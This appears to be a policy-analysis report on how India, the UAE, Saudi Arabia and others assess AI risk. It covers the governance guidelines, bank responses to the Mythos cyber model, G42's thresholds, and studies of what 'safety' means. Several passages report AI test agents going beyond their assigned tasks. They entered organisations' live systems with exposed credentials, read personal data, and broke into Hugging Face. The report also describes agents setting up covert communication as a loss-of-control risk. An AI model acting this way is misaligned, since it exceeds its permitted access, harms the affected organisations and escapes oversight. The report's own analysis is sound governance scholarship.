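The IT ministry published its main statement on AI risk in November 2025. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is based on seven principles, called sutras: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness, accountability, understandable design, and safety and resilience. They were adapted from a report on AI in finance that a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had published that August.

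The third and most distinctive principle is that, "all other things being equal", responsible innovation should take priority over "cautionary restraint". Read literally, this applies only when other considerations are equal, and they are not when a system might kill people. The advice to regulators, which has more practical effect, is to deal first with "real and present harm" or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary. The committee thought India didn't need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks", because existing laws on data, consumer protection and crime already covered many of the harms.

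The committee sorted the risks into six groups: malicious use, bias, poor transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. The list doesn't mention biological weapons. The committee wanted India to develop its own method of assessing risk, based on evidence of harm in India. Indian law, for instance, forbids doctors to reveal the sex of a foetus, because some families abort girls. In one of the committee's examples, AI that reads medical scans could help people get around this ban. A risk list written in Brussels or Washington would probably omit that danger.

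To collect such evidence, the committee proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report confidentially and without fear of penalties. This should work well for frequent harms such as deepfakes, but it is a poor way to learn about rare disasters. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in ten years, so ten years without such an entry would be only weak evidence that the danger doesn't exist.

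Recording near misses would help, but the committee's two definitions of an incident differ on whether near misses count. The definition in the main text, taken from the OECD, requires that some harm has occurred. The one in the glossary also covers unpredictable behaviour that could have caused harm, so officials using it could record a case where a model broke out of a test but damaged nothing.

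On loss of control, Ravindran and colleagues wrote that AI systems can develop in ways that are hard to predict. They recommended that people review important decisions, especially in critical infrastructure, and that automatic circuit breakers protect systems too fast for human oversight, such as high-speed share trading. They also warned that advanced systems might set up covert ways of communicating with each other and cause "disruptive loss of control". The committee took the risk seriously, but described the result as disruption to "public order and safety". Two months earlier, China's technical committee had written of AI competing with humanity for control. The Indian committee's safeguards are also for organisations that use AI in India, and don't cover how a laboratory in California, for example, should test an unreleased model.

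### From safety to impact

In February 2026, India hosted a summit in a series whose first meeting had been about AI safety. Krishnan told CSIS that India had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety" towards what AI could do for human development, and so had named its meeting the AI Impact Summit. He said Modi had repeatedly told officials not to look at AI with fear.

Krishnan said Indians are less afraid of AI than people in the West because they see it as a chance to catch up, and because office workers, whose jobs AI threatens most, are a smaller share of India's workforce. The second reason is weakened by India's large software and back-office industry, which employs such workers. Still, the public seems to share his optimism, so an elected government has little to gain from alarming voters about AI. His interviewer cited a survey in which 19% of Indians were more concerned than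 excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% of Americans.

Officials arranged the summit around seven working groups, including one on trusted AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *For People, Planet, and Progress*, this gave priority to questions that earlier summits had not put first, including who controls the resources that AI development depends on. Lele expected India to seek a broad, non-binding declaration and to judge its success by how many countries and companies took part. The theme of impact also suits that goal, since almost any government can support better health care, while a debate about slowing frontier development would have divided the guests.

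The Atlantic Council objected that safety should not be one theme among seven, because the other six depend on it. For example, a diagnostic tool that deceives its testers won't help rural patients. Krishnan had partly conceded this in his foreword to the Guidelines, writing that weak safety measures could hold back AI adoption. The move away from safety began before India joined it. The French hosts had called their 2025 meeting, where Vance spoke, an "action" summit.

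### Mythos and the banks

Indian ministers treated Mythos as an urgent danger to the banks. In April 2026 Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman and IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw met the heads of the banking system, and Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). She told banks to hire the best security specialists and to report suspicious activity to the cybersecurity agency CERT-In at once. She also wanted banks and agencies to share threat information in real time. Afterwards she said India needed "something far more versatile" to counter the new threats, Outlook Business reported. However, the authorities said Indian systems remained secure, according to its article *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In*.

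The Reserve Bank sent advisories to the institutions it supervises. In June its deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said the bank was fully prepared (Free Press Journal, *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*). In July its governor, Sanjay Malhotra, treated the danger as a reason to adopt AI more carefully but not more slowly, and urged banks both to adopt it and to strengthen their cybersecurity (Mirza (2026), *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity*).

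India's decision to start with the banks had a US precedent. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had summoned Wall Street leaders about two weeks before Sitharaman's meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). India also had practical reasons to start there. Its digital payments depend on shared public systems, including an identity scheme that covers about 98% of the population, so a single flaw could affect a huge number of people. The Reserve Bank had also thought about AI earlier than most Indian regulators. India's exposure and its existing institutions explain the decision at least as well as culture does.

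By July the government was considering a broader measure. *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the government would probably set up a single command centre under the IT ministry to coordinate central and state agencies. Unnamed officials expected the time available to respond to an attack to shrink drastically within months. They also said the ministry was preparing an AI law to give the centre its powers, although eight months earlier the Guidelines had found no need for a separate law. The officials were talking about cybersecurity, so the plan suggests they had raised their estimate of the risk from AI-assisted attacks, but not necessarily of the risk that people will lose control of AI.

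### Stray agents and criminals in one advisory

The testing incidents also affected India. On 15 October 2026, the agency CERT-In disclosed in one of its *Advisories* that AI companies had told it of models that entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The models went beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data. They got in with passwords and other credentials that the organisations had left exposed in places such as public code.

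In the same notice, CERT-In described attacks on Indian targets by criminals seeking money. The attackers had used freely available AI agents and cut the time between breaking in and doing damage from days to a few hours. Some victims who had only partly repaired their systems suffered a second, larger attack within days. CERT-In concluded that the root weaknesses in all the recent cases were "conventional".

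This is sensible advice for a security manager, since changing an exposed password keeps out both a stray test agent and a thief. Security companies gave similar advice in Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026), such as giving each AI agent as few permissions as possible. These companies sell products for this purpose, but their advice follows from what CERT-In found.

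But an exposed password explains only how a model got in, not why a model with a different task went in at all, which is what matters for loss of control. CERT-In's emphasis on passwords doesn't mean its staff think the models' behaviour is harmless. Its job is to protect Indian networks, and it rated the notice "critical".

None of the organisations that the test agents entered had noticed. CERT-In learned of these cases only because the companies reviewed their own records and chose to report them. India therefore depends on foreign companies for evidence about AI as well as for the models, and it cannot tell how many similar cases went unreported.

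### Reducing exposure without reaching the source

India is paying for four start-ups to build national models, but it trains no frontier model. It cannot order OpenAI to contain its agents better, but it can make its own banks harder to break into without anyone's permission. If AI agents made 100 serious attempts on Indian banks in a year, 5% succeeded, and each success cost 2 units, the expected loss would be 10 units. Better passwords and monitoring that halved the success rate would save 5 units, whether the agents came from a criminal or a laboratory.

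Better passwords in Indian banks would not prevent a loss-of-control disaster. Suppose such a disaster has a 2% chance of happening and would do India 1,000 units of damage, an expected loss of 20. If India acting alone has a 1% chance of persuading foreign developers to halve the risk, its effort is worth only 0.1 units. If joining a coalition raises the coalition's chance of success by 10 percentage points, joining is worth 1 unit. Securing the banks is still worth more on these invented numbers, but diplomacy is cheap and uses different staff, so India could do both.

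Speakers at a session of the New Delhi summit similarly argued that countries outside the American and Chinese race could influence frontier AI through coalitions, government purchasing and technical standards, according to the trade magazine Voice&Data. India has some bargaining power because, as Krishnan's interviewer pointed out, it has the second-largest number of ChatGPT users in the world. If India leaves it to Washington, Beijing and the companies to prevent loss of control and they fail, India will still suffer the consequences.

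The closest India has come to an official reply predates Mythos and the testing incidents. In December 2025 Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told parliament that the Guidelines did not allow "unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Lokmat Times, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). His statement answers critics who think India has no safeguards. But the Guidelines are mostly voluntary, and the models that entered Indian systems were still being tested abroad, where Indian deployment rules would not have applied.

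The Guidelines contain a better answer than Prasada's. Ravindran and colleagues wanted India's AI Safety Institute to test models, study emerging risks and work with its counterparts abroad. If the institute has the staff and access, India can help examine the source of the risk without building a frontier model, as Britain's AISI has done.

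## The Gulf states: sovereign computing power and economic diversification

The UAE and Saudi Arabia also depend on American chips and models, but they want foreign companies to depend on them in return. They are using their money, land and cheap energy to host the data centres in which companies train and run AI. Both governments hope this will become a major industry as the world buys less oil. Computing power is "sovereign" when it is on a country's own territory and under its own laws, but a data centre that needs an American licence for its chips is only partly sovereign.

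### What Emirati officials mean by safety

The UAE's national strategy aims to make the country a global leader in AI, and its first pillar is to "build a reputation", according to *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, a summary by the UN commission ESCWA. The National Defence College (2026) reported that Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, presented the strategy to a defence course in February 2026 as a way to raise the country's global standing.

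The UAE government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024) explains what the country wants internationally. The government aims to make the UAE a hub for AI innovation and to diversify the economy. Safety is the last of the paper's six principles, and the paragraph on it is mostly about cybersecurity. The paper doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. The closest it comes is supporting rules that would hold countries accountable for AI tools "intended to harm or destabilize nations". Such rules would cover a hostile government's cyber weapon, but not a model that breaks into a company's systems while trying to finish a test, because nobody intended the harm.

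Emirati officials have also considered catastrophic risks. In 2023 Al Olama warned that future AI could threaten humans by behaving unexpectedly, and that disaster would follow if regulation took too long (The National, 2023). The position paper published a year later omits this danger, but it was meant to attract partners and investors, so the omission is weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

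In July 2026, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Al Olama asked governments to shift their focus from regulation to "governance of impact and outcomes". He also said that the UAE would bring AI agents into half of government operations within two years, according to Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN* (2026). A government that relies this heavily on agents has a strong interest in whether they stay within their instructions. But the danger he stressed was that AI could become "tyrannical" if only a few controlled it, so he said countries should prioritize wider access to technology and infrastructure (Combs (2026), in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*). The worry is reasonable, and it also suits a country that sells access to infrastructure.

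Al Olama spoke about catastrophe again in October, this time in connection with autonomous weapons. He wanted the major powers to agree on rules for AI in destructive systems, according to *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* (Christou, 2026). Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, had raised a related problem in Geneva the year before, saying that governments could no longer assume that only states would own dangerous technology, or easily tell civilian from military uses (The National, 2025).

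### G42's thresholds

The most specific Emirati text on catastrophic risk comes from G42, the company at the centre of the country's AI plans. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, sets two thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards, one for biological weapons and one for automated cyberattacks. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory training in biology develop a weapon, or help design new weapons that would do substantially more damage.

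G42's framework has four levels of safeguards on how people use a model and four levels of security against theft. A model at the lowest security level may be suitable for open release. At higher levels, G42 adds encryption and requires more than one party to approve access.

G42's framework lists autonomous operation and manipulation only as possible future additions to its thresholds, although the company's press release said the thresholds would also cover "autonomous decision-making risks". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies by an American organisation that evaluates models, found only biological and cyber thresholds in G42's framework. METR had helped G42 develop the framework, so it had no obvious reason to understate what was in it.

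Meta's policy also left out loss of control and covered much the same two dangers as G42's, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The policies of Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean company Naver included misalignment or loss of control. American companies differed on whether to include loss of control, so an Emirati culture of risk is an unlikely reason for G42 to leave it out.

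METR also counted G42 among eight companies that had set conditions for halting development if their safeguards were not good enough. G42 promised annual external reviews, which could help outsiders check whether it keeps to those conditions. But the framework is written for G42's own models. When OpenAI runs a model in a G42 data centre, OpenAI presumably uses its own thresholds to decide whether the model is too dangerous. Another Emirati developer, the state-backed Technology Innovation Institute, which releases its Falcon models openly, made the same international safety commitments as G42 in Seoul in 2024. But it was not among the twelve developers that METR found had published a safety policy.

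### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

In Saudi Arabia the state plans AI development more directly. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) launched a national strategy in 2020 that aimed to attract about $20 billion of investment by 2030. The strategy is part of Vision 2030, the crown prince's programme to make the economy less dependent on oil. In May 2025 the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain, a company that builds data centres and AI models, with the crown prince as chairman.

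SDAIA's *AI Ethics Principles* (2023) sort AI systems into four levels, from little or no risk to unacceptable risk, by the harm they could do to people's safety, livelihoods and rights. The scale resembles the one in the EU's AI Act, and general-purpose models are equally hard to place on either.

In mid-2026, Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority separately asked the public to comment on guidelines for securing AI systems and reducing the associated cyber risks, according to *NCA Launches Public Consultation on “AI Cybersecurity Guidelines”* (2026). The consultation opened after Anthropic announced Mythos and before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so it could be partly a response to Mythos but not to the testing incidents. The authority stated its objectives too generally to show whether Mythos influenced the consultation.

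Qatar entered the business later. In December 2025 Qai, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, announced a $20 billion venture with the investment firm Brookfield to build AI infrastructure. Qatar also launched a Global Alliance for AI Ethics at the Geneva dialogue, according to a headline that appeared alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*. This is not enough evidence to show how Qatari officials judge catastrophic risk.

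### Chips in exchange for assurance

The US government controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, and its main fear in the Gulf has been that companies there could resell chips to China or let Chinese customers use them remotely. G42 once had close ties to Chinese technology companies but moved away from them before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The two companies backed the investment with a security agreement developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

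The largest deals since then began with President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025.

| Date | Deal | Size | Announced conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | US–UAE AI campus in Abu Dhabi, built by G42 | 5 gigawatts planned | The UAE aligns its security rules with America's, prevents diversion and funds US data centres at least as large |
| May 2025 | Stargate UAE, a cluster on that campus for OpenAI and its partners | 1 gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 | Needs US chip licences |
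| May 2025 | Humain and Nvidia, in Saudi Arabia | Up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 chips | Needs US chip licences |
| November 2025 | US export approvals for G42 and Humain | The equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each company | Strict security and reporting requirements |

The November approvals were small compared with the plans, since 35,000 such chips would use only a few per cent of the power of a 5-gigawatt campus. Both companies will therefore have to ask Washington for further approvals many times. Suppose G42 could gain 10 units by secretly serving a barred customer, with a 20% chance that Washington would find out and refuse future licences worth 100 units. The expected loss of 20 units exceeds the gain, so G42 should turn the customer away, whatever its managers think about AI disasters. Emirati officials have been open about the value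 of reassuring partners. Sharaf said that the 2024 position paper would enhance "trust with its strategic partners" (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024).

Under the same calculation, a host has little reason to worry about what an approved customer's model might do. If OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the host could still have met every announced condition, because the chips would have been where they were supposed to be, with an approved American customer and no Chinese company involved. Guarding chips makes it harder for a hostile group to steal a dangerous model or train one in secret, but in the testing incidents the companies were testing their own models.

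Chip policy also depends on the wider alliance. In 2026 the United States relaxed its AI chip curbs for the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline published alongside *Anthropic to Brief Financial Stability Board on Mythos Cyber Findings* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. If that support was the reason, the UAE gained more access to chips because it was a useful ally, not necessarily because it guarded them better.

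### War and the data centres

Emirati officials were describing AI-assisted attacks before the war. On 18 February 2026 Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, head of the UAE's Cybersecurity Council, put attempted breaches at between 90,000 and 200,000 a day, according to Aletihad's *71.4% of cyber threats targeting UAE state-sponsored* (2026). A few days later the council reported that unnamed terrorist groups had used AI to develop attack tools, and called this a "qualitative shift" in their methods (Claims Journal's *UAE Says It Foiled a Wave of Cyberattacks on Vital Sectors* (2026)).

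The war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February. Fortune (2026) reported that by July attempted cyberattacks on the UAE had risen to as many as 700,000 a day, and that cloud infrastructure in the Gulf had been physically attacked. Al Kuwaiti, who now named Iran as the enemy, warned that "wiper" software, which permanently erases data, could destroy hospital databases or the national registry, and that some attacks could reach backup systems. More than 40 proxy groups and sympathisers were thought to be involved, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran ‘weaponises ChatGPT’ as cyberattacks on UAE triple to 600,000*. He also said that hackers were using AI to find vulnerabilities in Emirati infrastructure (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Deploys ChatGPT in Growing Cyber Offensive Against UAE, Says Official*), which is a weaker form of the skill that made Mythos alarming.

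The daily totals are poor evidence of how dangerous the attacks were. A single automated scan can produce thousands of "attempts", and published wartime figures range from 500,000 to 700,000 a day. The figures also appear to come largely from officials whose job is to stop the attacks. Still, a government under attack from Iran has good reason to think first about how an enemy could use AI.

Officials have more clearly changed how they speak about cyberattacks than how they speak about physical attacks on data centres. Fortune wrote that the strikes and cyberattacks were forcing Gulf states to rethink how they protect digital infrastructure, but this was the magazine's judgment, not an official's. The strikes created a problem that export licences were not designed to solve, because a host that keeps every chip away from China can still lose its data centre to a missile.

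### Little official comment on the shared findings

Saudi Arabia and the UAE both had nominees on the scientific review's advisory panel, but neither government appears to have published an assessment of Mythos or the testing incidents. Anthropic was due to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Saudi Arabia is a member, unlike the UAE, so its officials may have learned more about Mythos in private.

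The UAE's cyber officials did talk about AI in general. In September Al Kuwaiti said that AI had made cyberattacks more complex (the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *محمد الكويتي: الذكاء الاصطناعي زاد من تعقيد الهجمات السيبرانية*, 2026). He called on citizens and companies to act as the first line of defence (Iqbal, *UAE's first line of cyber defence is 'the community,' says Al Kuwaiti*). That month his council and the company Open Innovation AI launched a specialised cybersecurity model (Al Bayan's *إطلاق نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي متقدم للأمن السيبراني خلال «جيسيك»*, 2026). By November he was explaining how the UAE defends itself with the latest AI tools (Al Bayan's *محمد الكويتي: حماية الفضاء السيبراني بأحدث أدوات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026). All this could equally be a response to Mythos or to Iran.

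Gulf newspapers covered Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Abu Dhabi paper Aletihad asked whether slowing down was realistic, in *دعوات إبطاء تطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), and the Saudi-owned paper Asharq Al-Awsat described a revived debate about human survival, in *New Warnings About the Risks of AI to Humanity* (2026). Neither article is a government position, and no Saudi or Emirati official seems to have publicly supported or rejected the proposal. The two governments had commercial reasons to stay out of a quarrel between President Trump and the heads of American AI companies, and they may also have had no settled view. Their silence therefore doesn't show how likely they think a disaster is.

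### What a host could enforce

The Gulf states could matter more to AI safety by hosting data centres than by doing research. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a data centre's owner can see who is renting them and how much electricity they use. A host could require customers to identify themselves, report large training runs and disclose serious incidents, and could cut off power to any that broke the rules. It could also keep models under test off the open internet, which would have given OpenAI a second barrier when its own failed in July.

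This power has limits. The host usually can't see what a model is doing, especially if the customer encrypts its work, and American companies that operate their own machines in the Gulf may not let the host inspect them. Customers can also leave. Suppose Gulf hosts had 10% of the world's computing power for frontier AI and shut out every customer who refused to report incidents. If all their customers refused and data centres elsewhere had spare capacity equal to 4% of the world total, the customers could move less than half of their work. If the spare capacity were 10%, they could move all of it, and the Gulf hosts would lose revenue without making anyone safer. A host therefore has the most power to impose conditions when chips are scarce.

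The US government could impose the same conditions through its chip licences or directly on American companies, so the Gulf governments' cooperation would matter most if Washington chose not to, or needed someone on site to check compliance. The security conditions announced so far came mainly from Washington and concern who uses the chips. Neither Gulf government is known to have added conditions on what its customers' models may do.

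## Do the governments mean the same thing by AI risk?

Two officials can seem to disagree about how likely an AI disaster is when they have different disasters in mind. Suppose an American and a Chinese official both put the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted cyberattack at 20%, and the chance of serious unrest caused by AI propaganda at 5%. A journalist asks each of them how likely an AI disaster is. The American thinks of the cyberattack and answers 20%. The Chinese official thinks of unrest and answers 5%. The newspapers then report a disagreement, even though the two officials agree about both risks. The journalist's question can also miss a real disagreement. If the American puts the chance of losing control of AI at 10% and the Chinese official puts it at 1%, the journalist won't learn that from their answers.

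### Which words appear near "safety"

The boldest claim that governments mean different things comes from Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They collected official EU, American and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a window of 15 tokens (words or fixed phrases) along the texts, one token at a time, and recorded which terms appeared together. Guo and Zhang then scored each pair of terms by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

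NPMI = log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x,y)

P(x) and P(y) are the shares of windows containing each term, and P(x,y) is the share containing both. Suppose "safety" appears in 20% of windows and "health" in 10%. By chance, both would appear in 2% of windows. If both appear in 8%, that is four times the rate expected by chance, and the base-2 logarithm of four is 2. Dividing 2 by 3.64, which is −log₂ of 0.08, gives a score of 0.55. A score of 0 means that two terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means that neither appears without the other.

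In the EU texts, the term closest to "safety" was "health" (0.517). In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383), a system's ability to keep working under difficult conditions, followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts it was "stability" (0.242), followed by testing and by people's rights and interests. Guo and Zhang also looked for the terms with the best-connected neighbours. These terms concerned certification procedures in the EU texts, sectors such as education and finance in the American texts, and the labelling of AI-generated content in the Chinese texts.

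One paper concludes that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. It calls this "structural incommensurability". On this view, officials who agree on the word "safety" are regulating different things, so coordination can fail even when they all want it to succeed.

The counts in Guo and Zhang's tables are a much weaker basis for this than the scores suggest.

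| Texts | Term closest to "safety" | Score | Windows with that term that also contain "safety" | All windows that contain "safety" | Times the closest term occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.517 | 73% | about 22% | 83 |
| United States | robustness | 0.383 | 93% | about 14% | 1 |
| China | stability | 0.242 | 95% | about 37% | at least 9 |

The American result rests on a single occurrence. A 15-token window passes over each word 15 times, and "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 windows. Both may well come from the same phrase. "Harm" is a better guide because it occurs 72 times, but "safety" appears in only 22% of the windows containing "harm", compared with 14% of all windows. "Safety" occurs 26 times in the American texts, compared with 154 times in the EU texts.

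The sizes of the Chinese and European scores also can't be compared. "Stability" appears alongside the Chinese word for safety more consistently than "health" appears alongside "safety" in Europe, yet its score is less than half as high. The Chinese word is so common that even "rights and interests", a term that never appears without it, scores only 0.225. The scores therefore don't show that Europeans link safety to health twice as strongly as the Chinese link it to stability.

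The windows may also cover more text than Guo and Zhang intended. The scores imply about 7,400 windows for the EU texts, 2,000 for the American ones and 6,200 for the Chinese ones. The AI Act alone is many times longer than 7,400 words, so the program must have discarded most words before counting. Guo and Zhang chose a window of 15 terms to match a single complex clause, but 15 surviving terms could cover several sentences. They also built a dictionary of more than 200 Chinese policy terms by hand, and their choice of phrases affects what counts as a neighbour. "High risk" appears twice in the EU list of neighbours with different scores, which suggests that the cleaning was imperfect.

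Finally, the texts differ in kind. The EU texts include a product law, so certification was bound to appear in them. The American texts include Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, and their most frequent term, "automated system", was typical of the Biden administration's guidance on civil rights. Readers can therefore infer very little from the American finding about Trump's officials. Guo and Zhang give no full list of documents, so readers can't check how much the results depend on the selection. The European finding is the most secure, since "health" occurs often and EU law regularly mentions health and safety together.

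### One Chinese word for safety and security

These texts use the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese terms for food safety, cybersecurity and national security, and in the name of Chen Yixin's Ministry of State Security. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, also uses the word in the title of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

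This makes the comparison uneven. Guo and Zhang counted "safety" and "security" separately in English but counted every use of *anquan* together. Some of the closeness between *anquan* and "stability" may therefore come from passages about what an English writer would call national security. It would be fairer to merge the two English words and test whether their neighbours still differed from those of *anquan*. Merging them would make a large difference because the American texts contain "security" 25 times, almost as often as "safety".

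Chinese officials can tell safety from security even though *anquan* covers both. TC260 used the word in documents that describe AI seizing control from humans. The difficulty arises mostly in translation. When a Chinese diplomat calls for AI *anquan*, the interpreter has to choose one English word. An American who hears "safety" may think of testing models for dangerous skills, while the speaker may also have meant protection from subversion or from foreign chip controls. Negotiators can deal with this by naming the specific harm, which is clear in both languages but takes longer.

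### A comparison that found no blocs

In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers (2026) found that other countries do not line up behind the three powers, as they might be expected to if the powers really had three separate ideas of AI. They took the latest national AI strategy of each of 56 countries from x.Machina, a database they co-founded, and scored it on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They designed the scoring to pick up similar ideas expressed in different words. From the themes they made two summary measures, one comparing the weight of ethics and regulation with that of growth and innovation, and the other showing how much a strategy emphasises practical delivery. They then grouped the countries by their full set of scores.

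| Group | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented | United States, Britain, Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Ethiopia, Italy, Sweden |
| Balanced, leaning towards the economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Greece |
| Balanced, leaning towards ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Little emphasis on any theme | UAE, Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi |

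The EU's members fall into all four groups, and the two Gulf states are in different ones. Antoine and Chalmers add that the American position depends on which document is used. They used the 2025 Action Plan, but the administration's March 2026 legislative recommendations would have put the United States elsewhere on the map.

Both results can be true because the two studies measured different things. Two strategies could each give a third of their pages to growth and a tenth to ethics, while one government uses "safety" to mean that medical software must not injure patients and the other uses it to mean that chatbots must not stir up unrest. Antoine and Chalmers would find these strategies similar, but Guo and Zhang would find them very different. None of the eight themes is safety, security or catastrophe, so grouping China with India doesn't show that they fear the same disasters.

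*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) describes a related pattern, "divergence within convergence", in which governments adopt the same general language but make different specific choices. Faveri and Bhasin coded the goals, methods and principles in 74 national strategies. Support for research appears in 71 of them and ethical use of AI in 68, but human-rights goals appear in only 23 and national-security goals in 15. Governments mostly write these strategies to plan and attract investment, so they are poor evidence of what officials fear.

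### Where American and Chinese texts name the same harm

Researchers who search for particular harms find more agreement. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, read in their original languages, and sorts 430 passages by the risk they describe. It finds at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. Both sides worried about unreliable systems, models whose workings nobody can explain, model theft, and AI assistance with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons.

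The two sides overlapped on weapons but approached them differently, which partly supports Guo and Zhang. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for dangerous chemical knowledge under "content security", a category that also covered gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much more a model would help a weapon-maker than the internet would. Officials can worry about the same poison attack under both approaches, but a filter that blocks forbidden answers doesn't measure how much a model helps an attacker. The institute later renamed the category to refer to red lines.

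Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern about loss of control in Chinese documents but far more in American ones. That comparison is now out of date because they collected the documents in April 2024, when Biden's order supplied much of the American material and TC260 had not yet published its framework. By late 2025, TC260 had made preventing loss of control a principle, while the US Commerce Department had left loss of control out of its statement on the renamed testing centre. The contrast between the two national governments may have reversed. The study's numbers are also less reliable than they look, since 16 of the documents came from companies and the researchers settled the degree of overlap by discussion.

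Joint statements are another sign of shared concern. Both countries signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that misuse or loss of control of AI could cause catastrophic harm, and they later agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Signing a general declaration commits a government to little. The nuclear agreement is better evidence that the two governments mean the same thing by AI risk, because it specifies one decision and who must make it.

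More recent rules are just as specific. Zhang and colleagues compared TC260's framework with the EU's Code of Practice and a California law of September 2025. All three cover cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI that escapes its developer's control. Zhang and colleagues also found that their threshold for an AI catastrophe, at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, was consistent with both the California law and the top level of China's disaster plan. American and Chinese rule-makers can therefore describe the same danger, although the California law isn't evidence of what the White House thinks.

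Their measurements can match too. In November 2025 the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported tests of fifteen Chinese models that write code. It rated two as high-risk, and one of its concerns was how often people without expertise could produce a complete attack program. An EU official could use that result directly, because the Code of Practice also covers whether a model lowers the barriers for attackers. The claim that governments are regulating things that can't be compared therefore fits general talk about "safety" fairly well but fails for several of the harms that would matter most.

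### What officials believe in private

Public texts rarely reveal how likely officials think a harm is, and a ministry with a frightening estimate would have good reasons not to publish it. Anonymous surveys give a better indication of what officials believe.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant survey, but it covers only Americans. Its 111 respondents were current and former civilian officials, military officers and outside specialists. A majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. Respondents also leaned towards caution in balancing speed against safety, and would not have made highly autonomous general-purpose systems a priority. These views differ sharply from the White House's talk of winning the race. At a minimum, the administration's speeches don't represent the views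 of everyone who works on American security.

The headline result counts a colonel who estimates the risk at 2% and would accept 1% together with an analyst who estimates 30% and would accept 10%, so it is still not a probability. The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stronger control of AI, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. The respondents also disagreed about what form a loss of control would take and whether anyone would notice it in time, so the phrase has no settled meaning even within one country's security community. They agreed much more when the question was precise. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 96% said humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

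Evidence from elsewhere is thin. In spring 2024, about 22 participants in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, rated the risks of AI development at 3.95 out of 5 on average. The risks they named included the erosion of citizens' knowledge and the growing power of AI companies. The panel is too small to represent officials in Brussels, and its rating isn't a probability. No comparable survey of Chinese, Indian or Gulf officials seems to have been published.

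The best source of probabilities for particular harms is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, some of them in government, in 37 countries. It covered 24 risks. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and read one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. For each risk they knew about, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

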